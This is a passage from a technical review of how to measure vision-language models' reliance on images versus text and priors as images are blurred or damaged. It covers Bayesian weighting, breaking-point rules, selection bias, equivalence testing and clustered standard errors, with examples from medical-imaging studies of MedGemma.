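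Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested this idea on 2,765 conflicts between a picture and a passage of text. In one, the picture shows a blue sky and the passage describes a grey one. Their equation is

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer against the picture's answer when the model receives both sources. The prior π is the same log-odds when the model receives only the question. The text evidence e_T is the change from π when the passage alone is added, and the visual evidence e_V is the change when the picture alone is added, which is usually negative. If the two sources are independent evidence about the answer, the weights β_T and β_V both equal 1 under Bayes' rule. Barua and colleagues instead estimated the weights, to allow for a model that counts one source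 too much or too little.

They used six blur widths from 0 to 32 pixels and six levels of word replacement from 0 to 100%, which gives 36 combinations. For each of four small open models, they fitted the weights on the 11 combinations with at most one damaged source, then predicted the log-odds for new questions in the other 25. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the log-odds that each rule predicted.

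| Model | Follow the more confident source | Add, both weights 1 | Add, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The fitted equation clearly beats the rule of following the more confident source, but that rule had no fitted weights. When neither method has fitted weights, adding the evidence leads by only 0.03 to 0.11. On RealworldQA, one of the three question sets, adding the evidence this way does slightly worse than following the more confident source for three of the four models.

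A random forest provides better evidence against switching. This flexible statistical method could have learned to follow one source at a time, but given the same inputs as the fitted equation, it raised R² by at most 0.015. The weights also seem stable. When Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring them, and rewrote the passages to give weaker support instead of replacing words, the old weights predicted almost as well as newly fitted ones.

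This is good evidence that the models combine the two sources gradually, but not that evidence from a picture fades gradually. The equation uses values of e_V measured separately for each picture at each blur width, so it could still fit perfectly if a picture's evidence vanished suddenly at a blur width of 4 pixels.

The log-odds are also only a proxy for what a model would write. When the models reasoned before choosing, their choice matched the sign of s in 75 to 82% of the cases where swapping the option letters didn't change the choice.

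### Following the text while trusting the image more

A model that usually gives the text's answer seems to trust text more than images. Qwen3.5-4B on RealworldQA shows why this doesn't follow. Its fitted weights are 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images, so a unit of visual evidence counts for about one and a half times as much. But with undamaged inputs, the average text evidence is 4.77 and the average visual evidence only −1.65, with a prior of −0.10:

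s = 0.477 × 4.77 + 0.707 × (−1.65) − 0.10 ≈ 1.0

The models follow the text because the passage states its answer outright, while they have to infer the other answer from the picture. Across the four models and three question sets, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence. GLM-4.6V-Flash gave images more weight than text on every set, while Gemma3-4B weighted the two about equally or gave text slightly more weight.

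In this example, log-odds of 1.0 mean a 73% probability of the text's answer. If the picture gave no evidence, the log-odds would be 2.2 and the probability 90%. The picture therefore lowers that probability by 17 percentage points, even though the text's answer is always more likely than the picture's. A tester who recorded only which answer was more likely would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the picture.

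The effect of a picture on the answers also depends on what else the model receives. Suppose a more explicit passage raised the log-odds from 2.2 to 5 when there was no visual evidence. The picture would still lower them by 1.2, but the probability would fall only from 99.3 to 97.9%. With a 5-point tolerance, the tester would find no dependence even on a perfectly sharp picture. A dependence threshold therefore applies only when the other inputs are the same as in the test.

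### When the image contradicts the prior

In these conflicts the opposition to the picture came mostly from a passage. Vankadaru and DuTell studied pictures that contradict the prior itself, like the pirate with an eagle. They included a conflict for a given model only if the model gave the usual answer without the picture. They then fitted

log-odds that the image wins = a ln τ − bπ + c

where π is the strength of the prior without the picture, and τ measures clarity. For a blur of σ pixels, τ is 1/(1 + σ²). The weights a and b say how much clarity and the prior matter, and c is a constant.

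Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the 11 open models. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose prior weight might be zero. The two effects were also additive, so a given loss of clarity lowered the log-odds by about the same amount whether the prior was weak or strong. A term that let one effect depend on the other differed reliably from zero in only two of 28 fits. In the seven fits where images were degraded at a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced the image's share of wins by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong.

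They also tested three commercial models.

| Model | Image wins, sharp | Image wins, strongest blur | Clarity weight a | Prior weight b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 76% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 84% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 91% | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The clarity weight was clearly above zero for all three models, but the prior weight was clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol. The companies' interfaces didn't provide usable log-odds for every model, so Vankadaru and DuTell used the average prior of the open models, which may be a poor substitute. That may not fully explain the other two models' prior weights, because Gemini's was still indistinguishable from zero (−0.05) when calculated from its own log-odds.

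The small drops under blur don't show that these models cope better than the open ones. The strongest blur was 8 pixels on pictures up to 1,024 pixels wide, equivalent to less than 3 pixels on a picture 336 pixels wide.

For the open models, the equation based on clarity and prior strength explained only 3 to 10% of the deviance on new items, relative to a baseline that predicted the same chance of an image win for every item. Given one conflict that the image won and one that it lost, the equation ranked them correctly 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equation describes a reliable average tendency but leaves most of the differences between items unexplained.

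Barua and colleagues' much higher figures are for a different task. They measured how much evidence the model got from each picture at each blur width, whereas Vankadaru and DuTell used the blur width itself. The same blur removes more evidence from some pictures than from others. This difference in measurement is probably a major reason for the gap, although the two groups also predicted different things, log-odds in one study and wins in the other.

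### Questions with numerical answers

Unlike a yes-or-no answer, which can only switch, a numerical estimate can move partway towards the prior. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine models on BayesBench, a set of four tasks that require such estimates. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines, the straight-line distance between the ends of a path, and the duration of a conversation. They also had access to their earlier trials, so they could learn what values to expect.

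The simplest Bayesian account of these estimates is

estimate = w × expected value + (1 − w) × true value

where w is the weight of the prior. If the expected marker position is 0.5 and the true one is 0.9, a w of 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.78, and a w of 0.9 gives 0.54. BayesBench treats a weight above 0.9 as a sign that the model is essentially ignoring the stimulus. This works like a tolerance, since the estimate then moves by less than a tenth of any change in the true value.

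The benchmark's consistency score measures how often w rises when it should, for example after the tester blurs the picture or gives the model a longer history. More accurate models generally scored higher. In the line-ratio task, many models also gave a blurred picture less weight relative to the text. These results show that models often adjust in the right direction, but the score doesn't measure whether they do so smoothly, because a tiny rise in w counts as much as a large one.

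GPT-5 Mini had the opposite problem from a mirage. It estimated path distances almost perfectly from a written description and much less well from a picture. When given both, it should have nearly ignored the picture, but it gave the picture too much weight. A high dependence threshold is therefore not always good, because a model can keep using evidence that makes its answers worse.

### Smooth averages from abrupt switches

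Most curves in this field are averages over many questions, and an average can be smooth even if no single question's curve is. A small simulation with two sets of 100 pairs of X-rays shows this.

In the switching set, the model reads both images of a pair perfectly up to some blur width and always answers yes beyond it. This width varies from pair to pair: it is typically 8 pixels, and for half of the pairs it falls between about 5 and 13 pixels. In the fading set, all pairs are alike, and the difference in yes rates between the two images shrinks gradually as the blur widens.

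| Blur width | Switching set: pairs read perfectly | Switching set: pairs not read at all | Fading set: difference in every pair | Average difference in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 99 | 1 | 99 points | 99 points |
| 2 pixels | 95 | 5 | 95 points | 95 points |
| 4 pixels | 82 | 18 | 82 points | 82 points |
| 8 pixels | 50 | 50 | 50 points | 50 points |
| 16 pixels | 18 | 82 | 18 points | 18 points |
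| 32 pixels | 5 | 95 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 64 pixels | 1 | 99 | 1 point | 1 point |

The two sets have identical averages, so no curve fitted to those averages could distinguish them. With a 5-point tolerance, the dependence threshold is about 31 pixels in both. But at 32 pixels, the model in the switching set still relies completely on the image for five patients and not at all for the other 95, while in the fading set the image has a slight effect for every patient.

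Real questions could easily combine both patterns. If each pair fades along a cumulative normal curve of width w, and the pairs' midpoints are normally distributed with standard deviation v, the average is also a cumulative normal curve, with width √(w² + v²). For example, if the midpoints have a standard deviation of one doubling of the blur width, the average curve has a width of 1 doubling when every pair switches instantly and 1.12 doublings when each pair fades with a width of half a doubling. It is therefore hard to tell from the slope of an average curve how quickly any one answer stops depending on the image.

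Psychologists encountered this problem in studies of learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (2015) cites an early warning by William Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same average. People may each discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so the group seems to learn gradually. According to *Slow or sudden* (2022), averaging over animals also hides how rapidly many of them go from novice to expert.

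An individual's curve can also consist of several smooth pieces joined at transition points, rather than a simple step. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 learning curves from people practising four mental tasks. Piecewise curves of this kind fitted these better than the single smooth curve usually seen in averaged data.

A steep average is more informative because it can arise only if most items change quickly and at similar levels. FLIPACT's step-like yes rates are one example. In Barua and colleagues' data, a 2-pixel blur moved Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the picture to the text on scanned documents, while the shift was more gradual on photographs. Small print probably becomes unreadable at a similar blur in most documents, whereas objects in photographs vary more in size.

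To find out which pattern applies, the tester has to follow individual pairs across all the blur widths, measuring either the log-odds or the yes rate over many repeated calls at a higher temperature. Single yes-or-no answers aren't enough, because at temperature zero an answer switches even if its log-odds decline smoothly. The tester can then line the pairs up at their own midpoints before averaging. If the midpoints come from noisy answers, lining up and averaging those same answers can create a false step, so the tester should find the midpoints with half of the calls and average the other half.

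### When the prior wins and when the image stops mattering

As blur increases, the prior usually outweighs the image before the image stops having any effect. In an invented example, a model's prior favours the usual answer by log-odds of 1. One image of a pair supports an unusual answer, and the other supports the usual answer equally strongly. The strength of this evidence is 4 at a blur of 2 pixels and halves each time the blur doubles.

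| Blur width | Unusual answer, image supports it | Unusual answer, image contradicts it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 95% | 1% | 95 points |
| 4 pixels | 73% | 5% | 68 points |
| 8 pixels | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| 16 pixels | 38% | 18% | 20 points |
| 32 pixels | 32% | 22% | 10 points |
| 64 pixels | 29% | 25% | 5 points |

The prior overtakes the image at 8 pixels, where the evidence has fallen to 1, the same strength as the prior. The image still makes a difference of 38 points there, and the dependence threshold with a 5-point tolerance is about 63 pixels. With a prior of 3 and the same evidence, the overtaking level would be just under 3 pixels and the dependence threshold about 15. A stronger prior lowers both levels, even though the image is no harder to read.

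At temperature zero, the two levels are the same for this pair. Beyond 8 pixels the model gives the usual answer to both images, and only the log-odds show that the image still has an effect. The two levels differ again across a set of questions with different priors, because the image can still determine the answers to questions with weak priors after the prior determines most of the others.

Vankadaru and DuTell's results show such a gap. At their strongest blur, four of the models followed the image in only 33 to 49% of the conflicts, so the prior outweighed it on most items. But by construction, the models always follow the prior in these conflicts when there is no image, so the blurred image was still changing a third to a half of the answers. Some of that could be an effect of having any image at all. This is unlikely to explain most of it for LLaVA-1.5, one of the four, since nearly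 all of its answers that followed the image disappeared when a plain grey picture replaced the original.

Their equation can estimate the overtaking level but not the dependence threshold. If the clarity weight is 0.31 and the model follows a sharp image in 75% of conflicts, the prior overtakes the image at a blur of about 6 pixels. The image's share would fall to 5% only at a blur of about 680 pixels, which is twice the width of the picture that LLaVA-1.5 receives and would leave that picture uniform.

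## Which statistical errors produce a false breaking point?

Hao and Floresca's study comes closest to a full dependence test. They followed individual medical cases through increasing damage to find where a model's answers break down. They also repeated their analysis with other rules and prompts, which showed how far a breaking point can move without any change to the model.

The study screened three open models, MedGemma, LLaVA-Med and Ovis, on three sets of medical images. VQA-RAD has yes-or-no questions about radiology images, APTOS has photographs of the retina to grade for diabetic eye disease, and HAM10000 has images of skin lesions to classify into seven types. Every question also had an option to abstain. A case was included only if the model answered it correctly and confidently with the clean image, where confidently meant an entropy below 0.30 nats. With two options, that is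 a probability above roughly 91% on one of them.

MedGemma met this standard on 33 to 59% of the cases in each set. LLaVA-Med met it on only 24 cases in total and Ovis on none, so the main results concern only MedGemma. Hao and Floresca took up to 64 cases for each correct answer and damaged every image with noise and, separately, blur, at 15 levels from clean (0) to completely black (14).

In the MedGemma study, the breaking threshold is the first level at which the share of confident correct answers falls to the score a model would get by always giving the most common correct answer in the sample. The mirage rate is how often MedGemma still answered at that level instead of abstaining, whether the answers were right or wrong.

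| Images and damage | Cases | Reference | Breaking level | Still answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, noise | 256 | 25% | 4 | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| Retina, blur | 256 | 25% | 7 | 16.0% | 7.4% |
| Skin, noise | 346 | 18.5% | 3 | 100% | 36.4% |
| Skin, blur | 346 | 18.5% | 5 | 100% | 35.0% |
| Radiology, noise | 128 | 50% | 8 | 84.4% | 67.2% |
| Radiology, blur | 128 | 50% | 7 | 86.7% | 67.2% |

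Hao and Floresca state that this boundary does not show that the visual evidence is gone, or that any single answer is independent of the image. The last column supports them, since two thirds of the answers to the radiology questions were still correct at the supposed break. The rule counts only confident correct answers, so a loss of confidence can trigger it while most answers stay right. When they counted all correct answers instead, the break for skin images under noise moved from level 3 to level 10.

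A bootstrap would not have revealed this error, because it measures only how much the breaking level varies with the sample of cases and assumes that the rule for finding that level is sound. For the same skin images, the 95% bootstrap interval for the breaking level ran from 3 to 3.

MedGemma never broke on some radiology cases, answering 37 of the 128 correctly at every level of noise, including the black image, and 32 at every level of blur. The correct answer was "No" in 34 of the 37 and 28 of the 32. A correct answer to a black image can only come from the prompt, even though it makes the case look extremely robust.

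### Confidence that stays high

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, give good reasons to doubt that a tester can find the breaking point from the model's own uncertainty. They tested 40 models on 24,894 question-answer pairs, using clean images and images damaged at two levels. Three radiologists set the levels so that the milder one left the diagnostic features intact and the stronger one made diagnosis hard but still feasible.

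Confidence was measured by asking each question ten times. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and an even spread over the options gives 0. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every model, and the gap grew as the damage increased. If anything, this measure understates confidence, since a model that gave the right answer 85% of the time and each of three wrong ones 5% of the time would score only about 0.58.

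Averaged over all models and six clinical tasks, accuracy was 3.0 points lower with damaged images than with clean ones, a smaller loss than the paper's word "collapse" suggests. Repeated answers also can't show where an answer comes from, because a model that gives the same answer to every black image would have a confidence of 1.

Hao and Floresca found a similar problem when they measured confidence from the option probabilities. From the breaking level to the last level before black, 78.5% of MedGemma's wrong answers about blurred skin images were still below the entropy cut-off.

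### Keeping only the cases the model got right

If a tester keeps only the questions that a model answered correctly on clean images, the accuracy curve starts at exactly 100%, and some of the fall that follows may be an artefact of that selection. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a mild blur doesn't change that chance. The tester asks each question once with clean images and keeps the roughly 700 that the model gets right. When the tester repeats those questions with the mild blur, the model gets about 70% of them right. Accuracy appears to drop by about 30 points at the first level of blur, only because some of the original correct answers were lucky.

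Variation of this size is realistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports two runs of an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model on the same 40 difficult mathematics and programming problems. The runs were both right or both wrong on only 31 of the problems.

Hao and Floresca read MedGemma's probabilities directly, so repeating the same prompt would have given the same answer. A slight change to the prompt shows that some of the successes were luck. They rechecked the confident, correct cases they had selected to define reliable behaviour, keeping the images clean but reversing the order of the answer options. MedGemma was still confident and correct on 85.5% of the selected retina images, 67.2% of the radiology questions and 39.6% of the skin images.

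Selecting successful cases probably raises the floor too. The radiology sample had equal numbers of yes and no cases, so a constant answer would score 50%, but MedGemma got 63.3% right with black images. This selection favours questions whose wording points to the right answer, and the successful cases had a higher Prior Harnessing Index than the rest (2.43 against 1.00).

Stricter case selection can also change the breaking level. When Hao and Floresca kept only retina cases with a clean-image entropy below 0.05, 94 of the 256 remained. The breaking level under blur moved from 7 to 5, and the share of cases the model still answered at the breaking level rose from 16.0% to 92.6%.

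To correct this, the tester can choose the cases with one set of calls and measure the whole curve, including the clean level, with another. If the model is deterministic, the second set needs a different option order or wording. The skin curve would then start near 40% instead of 100%, and the tester would see how much of the fall comes from the damage. Testing every question and estimating the lapse rate, as in an ordinary fit, avoids the problem altogether. Selection is still reasonable for someone who wants to know when reliable cases fail, as long as they don't treat the result as the model's general failure rate, as Hao and Floresca also point out.

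Option order affected abstention even more than correctness. MedGemma abstained on all 256 black retina images when the abstention option came last, and on none when it came first or in the middle. At the original breaking level for blurred retina images, it still answered 16.0% of cases in the original order, 83.2% in the reversed order and 8.6% in the rotated order. No single letter or meaning explains the pattern across all three orders, so Hao and Floresca conclude only that abstention depends on where the option appears.

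The preference for "No" is just as fragile. On the same 120 clean radiology cases, MedGemma answered "No" to 65.8% in the original order and "Yes" to 77.5% in the reversed one. A tester who used only one order would therefore report that the model is cautious or biased towards healthy findings, when the layout could have caused either result. Testers can check for this by running the whole curve in several orders and reporting the range, which takes comparatively little effort.

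### Stopping at the first crossing

Suppose a model's true accuracy is the same at 14 levels of blur, and lies one standard error above the cut-off that defines a break. At each level, chance alone pushes the measured accuracy below the cut-off 16% of the time. If the levels have independent errors, the probability of at least one false crossing is

1 − 0.841¹⁴ ≈ 0.91

A rule that reports the first crossing finds a breaking point 91% of the time in a model that never breaks. It finds one by the fourth level half of the time. If the true accuracy is two standard errors above the cut-off, the overall rate is still 28%.

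Using the same questions at every level lowers the risk of a false breaking point because the errors move together. If all 14 levels share exactly the same error, the probability is 16%. When the errors are independent, requiring several crossings in a row also lowers the risk. Two in a row occur by chance in about 25% of such experiments, and three in a row in about 4%.

Statisticians know this problem from drug-dose studies, which look for the dose at which a response first rises above its baseline. *Threshold estimation based on a P-value framework* (2010) warns that setting the threshold at the first point where the estimated response exceeds zero usually makes it far too low.

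In *Threshold estimation based on a p-value framework in dose-response and regression settings*, Mallik, Sen and colleagues (2011) instead use all the levels at once. They test at every level whether the response is at its baseline, then fit a single step to the resulting p-values. The p-values are close to 0 where the response clearly differs from the baseline. Where it doesn't, they scatter between 0 and 1 and average one half.

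For a blur test, the p-values at levels 1 to 14 might be 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.12, 0.01, 0.02, 0.00, 0.63, 0.35, 0.88, 0.47, 0.71 and 0.29. The first p-value above 0.05 is at level 5, but the best-fitting step lies between levels 8 and 9, because one unlucky result at level 5 hardly affects the fit.

This method assumes that the response reaches its baseline somewhere. If the model's dependence on its evidence fades without reaching zero, the step marks the point where the experiment has too few trials to detect what remains, and it moves outwards as the tester adds more.

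False crossings were probably a minor problem for Hao and Floresca, whose curves mostly fell steeply. The breaking level was within one step of the reported level in at least 99.4% of bootstrap resamples, and four random draws of the noise all gave the same level. They still describe the breaking level as a first crossing rather than a permanent change.

### No significant difference is not the same as no dependence

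Another common rule places the break at the first level where accuracy no longer differs significantly from the no-evidence baseline. A small experiment can miss real differences, so a tester who collects less data is more likely to find a false break.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with blurred images and 45% without images. With 200 questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, and a significance test at the 5% level would miss the difference 83% of the time. If the measured difference were also 5 points, its 95% interval would run from −5 to +15, so the data would be compatible with the blurred images adding 15 points.

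To detect the difference with 80% probability, which statisticians call 80% power, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

different questions in each condition. The 800 or so that make the expected difference equal to two standard errors detect it only about half of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for this kind of power analysis.

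A larger sample doesn't fix the rule, because the test then detects differences too small to matter. Kaplan warns more generally that "not significantly different from zero" does not mean equivalent. The alternative is an *equivalence test*, in which the tester fixes a tolerance in advance and declares two conditions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within it. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the tolerance.

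The next table shows both rules applied to the invented blur curve from the section on fitting, which falls from 85% to a floor of 45%. In this example, the measured accuracies happen to equal the true ones, and the tester tries widths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels.

| Questions per condition | First width with no significant difference | First width that passes a 5-point equivalence test |
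|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 pixels | None |
| 100 | 16 pixels | None |
| 1,000 | 32 pixels | 64 pixels |
| 10,000 | 64 pixels | 32 pixels |

The true dependence threshold with a 5-point tolerance is 20 pixels, so the correct answer among the tested widths is 32. As the sample grows, the significance rule's estimate rises from 8 to 64 pixels, and it would keep rising with more data and wider blurs. The equivalence test gives no threshold when the sample is too small, which is much safer than giving a false one, and it settles on 32 once the sample is large enough.

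Showing that an image adds almost nothing to accuracy takes many questions. If accuracy is 45% with or without the image, a test with 80% power needs about 1,700 questions per condition to show that the difference is within 5 points, and about 10,600 to show that it is within 2 points. If the image adds 2.5 points, a 5-point tolerance requires about 4,900 questions per condition. A tester should calculate the number of questions needed before choosing the tolerance, and should not widen the tolerance after seeing the results.

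The two kinds of test can give different results, as an example from Kaplan shows. To check the method, Kaplan included a way of running the model that in theory leaves its output unchanged. For one of the two models, the quality rating still came out 0.14 points lower on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The difference is statistically significant but within the tolerance of 0.3 that Kaplan had fixed in advance.

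Correcting for tests at many levels can also make a false breaking point more likely. *evalci* applies Holm's method, which compares the smallest of 14 p-values with 0.05/14 and relaxes the limit for each larger one. These stricter limits reduce the risk of claiming a difference that isn't there, but they increase the risk of missing a real one, which is the more serious error in a threshold test.

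A better method is to start at the most degraded level and run equivalence tests towards the clean end, stopping at the first failure. The threshold is the last level that passed. The overall risk of a false claim stays at 5% without correction for multiple testing, because the order is fixed in advance and each level is tested only if every more degraded level has passed.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

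These sample sizes refer to different questions. A tester who sends 100 questions ten times each has 1,000 answers, but the ten answers to one question tend to agree. If m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective number of independent answers is

(total answers) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 180 independent ones. The standard error at 50% accuracy is then 3.7 points, while a formula that ignores the repetition gives 1.6. At temperature zero, ρ is usually close to 1, so the 1,000 answers carry little more information than 100 independent ones.

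*Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 people with image classifiers on pictures that range from a duck to a rabbit. It turns each classifier into 19 simulated participants by drawing random answers from the classifier's probabilities, which is a workable way to put people and classifiers on the same scale. But the simulated participants are copies of one classifier, so the intervals around its curve mostly reflect the random draws. Using 1,900 copies would make the intervals a tenth as wide without adding any information about the classifier.

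Paraphrases of the same question are not independent samples either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six versions of each of 30 questions, or 180 prompts, and resamples by question rather than by prompt.

A formula can make the same correction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adds a term to the usual squared standard error for answers that belong to the same cluster c:

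SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score of answer i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average, and n is the number of answers. If the answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

A cluster can be larger than a question, such as all the images from one hospital. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that evaluations often draw on only 2 to 10 sources, and that the usual clustered standard errors are too small with so few. It proposes estimating the variation between sources from data outside the test. The usual clustered standard errors are also too small for a dependence test on scans from three hospitals, however many scans each hospital supplied.

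Data are *overdispersed* when results vary more than independent trials would. One cause is a random choice shared by every case at a level. Besides damaging images, Hao and Floresca replaced words in the prompt with synonyms. Their main analysis used the same random replacements for every case in a condition, so it in effect sampled one altered prompt per condition. In one configuration, accuracy on the skin images was 45.8% with shared replacements and 67.1% when each case had its own. Four runs with separate replacements differed by at most 3.9 points. The standard error for 346 independent cases is at most 2.7 points, which is too small to account for the 21-point gap.

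The best remedy is to draw the damage separately for each case. A tester can also estimate the excess variation from a fitted curve by dividing the deviance by the value expected from chance. In the earlier example with seven blur widths, that value is about 5, so a deviance of 20 gives a ratio of 4, and the standard errors should double. This estimate is valid only if the curve has the right shape and floor.

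Testers miss other variation because they never change its source. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied evaluations in which one AI model judges another's output. Ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small because they left out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. As the number of items grew, 95% intervals contained the true value less often because they narrowed around a result specific to one judge and one prompt. A tester who uses an AI judge to decide whether a reply counts as an abstention faces the same risk.

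Human experiments give some idea of how much this can affect thresholds. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* (Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert, 2018) measured how small a difference in wrist angle 33 people could feel, in five sessions on different days. Simulations that gave each person a fixed psychometric function predicted a test-retest reliability of 0.768, but the measured reliability was 0.212. Simulations in which each person's function shifted between sessions predicted 0.207, and suggested that even a perfect procedure could reach a reliability of only 0.552.

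A model's threshold can change with the wording, the option order or an unannounced update, and bootstrapping the data from one run doesn't capture that variation. Repeating a smaller version of the whole test under several of these conditions gives a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty better than enlarging a single run would.

### Thresholds outside the tested range

Fitting a curve produces a threshold estimate even if every tested image was clearer than the threshold. Suppose a tester measures the invented blur curve only at 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, with 200 questions at each width. Even if the tester knows the curve's floor, top and logistic shape exactly, the 95% interval for the 20-pixel threshold runs from roughly 9 to 43 pixels. Adding widths of 16, 32 and 64 pixels narrows it to about 12 to 31. Uncertainty about the shape would widen both intervals.

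If the model still depends on the evidence at the most degraded level, the data support only a bound, such as "above 8 pixels". Similarly, the rule that Hao and Floresca used gives no threshold when the curve never reaches the reference.

The *MedQ-Deg* data could not support a dependence threshold because the radiologists removed images in which the damage had destroyed the features needed for an answer, so the scale ends while evidence remains. Liu and colleagues also report a "cliff effect", in which many models lost little accuracy at the milder level of damage and much more at the stronger one. With only three levels, that pattern depends on how far apart the levels are. If the second step removes three times as much information as the first, accuracy that falls in proportion to the information removed will also look like a cliff.

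### Curves that fall and rise again

Many threshold rules assume that accuracy only falls as damage increases, but MedGemma's accuracy on the radiology questions fell well below its black-image score and then rose again.

| Damage level | Correct, noise | Abstained, noise | Correct, blur | Abstained, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 76.6% | 6.2% | 67.2% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 48.4% | 21.1% | 32.8% | 43.0% |
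| 14 (black) | 63.3% | 11.7% | 63.3% | 11.7% |

A tester who used the black image as the baseline, and looked for the point where accuracy falls to 63.3%, would place the breaking point under blur soon after level 7. But at level 10 the model's accuracy is 30 points below that baseline. The model is clearly responding to something in the blurred picture, perhaps only to the blur, since it abstains far more often. A two-sided equivalence test would reject level 10 as a match to the baseline, while a rule that checks only for a fall in accuracy would accept it. Paired images would then show whether the response depends on the picture's content.

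A return to the right answer at the end of the scale can also be misleading. Hao and Floresca classified 64 of the 346 skin-image cases as recoveries because the answer went from right to wrong and back to right. All 64 were actinic keratoses, a kind of sun damage, and MedGemma gave that answer for every black skin image, so its default answer happened to match the truth. Without the black level, recoveries on the radiology questions fall from 42 to 2 under noise and from 47 to 20 under blur.

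Testers should check a bump in the middle of a curve before explaining it. When Hao and Floresca replaced 25, 50 and 75% of the eligible words in the skin prompts, accuracy was 80.7%, 91.3% and 70.8%, respectively. These figures come from the shared random replacements, so one lucky set of synonyms could have caused the improvement at 50%. If a bump still appears with new random draws, the tester should report every level at which dependence is above the tolerance and count the threshold from the last of them.

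### What pairing and hierarchical models recover

Asking the same questions in both conditions removes much of the noise, because hard questions lower both scores together. The size of a paired test depends on d, the share of questions whose answer changes between right and wrong. With a difference δ between the two accuracies, a test with 80% power needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Comparing 45% with 50% again takes about 1,560 questions if the answers in the two conditions are unrelated (d = 0.5), but 460 are enough if only 15% of the questions change (d = 0.15). The same reduction in d lowers the requirement for an equivalence test with a 5-point tolerance from about 1,700 questions to about 510. A low d is plausible near a dependence threshold, because most answers there should come from the prior in both conditions.

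Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that a paired difference typically had about half the variance of an unpaired one. Wang also separates *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction noise*, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Repeating a question reduces only the prediction noise. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so repeated calls help more there than one might expect from the clustering arithmetic.

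| Comparison of two models | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

One model differs less between two levels of blur than two models differ from each other, so the gain could well be greater in a dependence test. The gain is limited because averaging can't remove the data noise. Results from 164 problems are still weak evidence about a different kind of problem.

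Error in a shared baseline shifts every comparison in the same direction. If the tester measures the no-evidence condition once and it comes out 3 points too high by chance, every blur level looks 3 points closer to the baseline, and the threshold drops. Kaplan saw this effect in a pilot that compared every version of a model with a single run of the original. The share of score variance common to all versions tested on a prompt was 0.49, and averaging two runs of the original cut it to 0.12. In a dependence test, the baseline should therefore get more calls than any single blur level.

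A *hierarchical model* describes all the answers with one set of equations. It gives each question its own difficulty or midpoint, and assumes that these values come from a common distribution, whose width it estimates from the data. This is useful for individual cases, whose measured breaking points are very noisy. Suppose the true midpoints of a set of questions have a standard deviation of half a doubling of the blur width, and the tester measures each midpoint with a standard error of one doubling. The measured midpoints will then have a standard deviation of about 1.1 doublings, more than twice the true value. The hierarchical model would move each one 80% of the way towards the average, so a case that seems to break very early usually turns out to be ordinary.

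The assumption of a common distribution can be wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of reading passages with several questions each, where the questions are nearly redundant for some passages but not others. A simple hierarchical model uses a single figure for how much the questions about a passage have in common, so it averages over that difference. The clustered standard error doesn't depend on this assumption. Testers can check whether the hierarchical model's intervals are too narrow by computing both on held-out data.

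## What would a standard evidence-dependence audit contain?

A threshold depends on the blur scale, the tolerance, the prompt and the choice of questions, so two careful testers can get very different numbers for the same model. Clinics that test hearing and sight had a similar problem and solved most of it by agreeing on a procedure.

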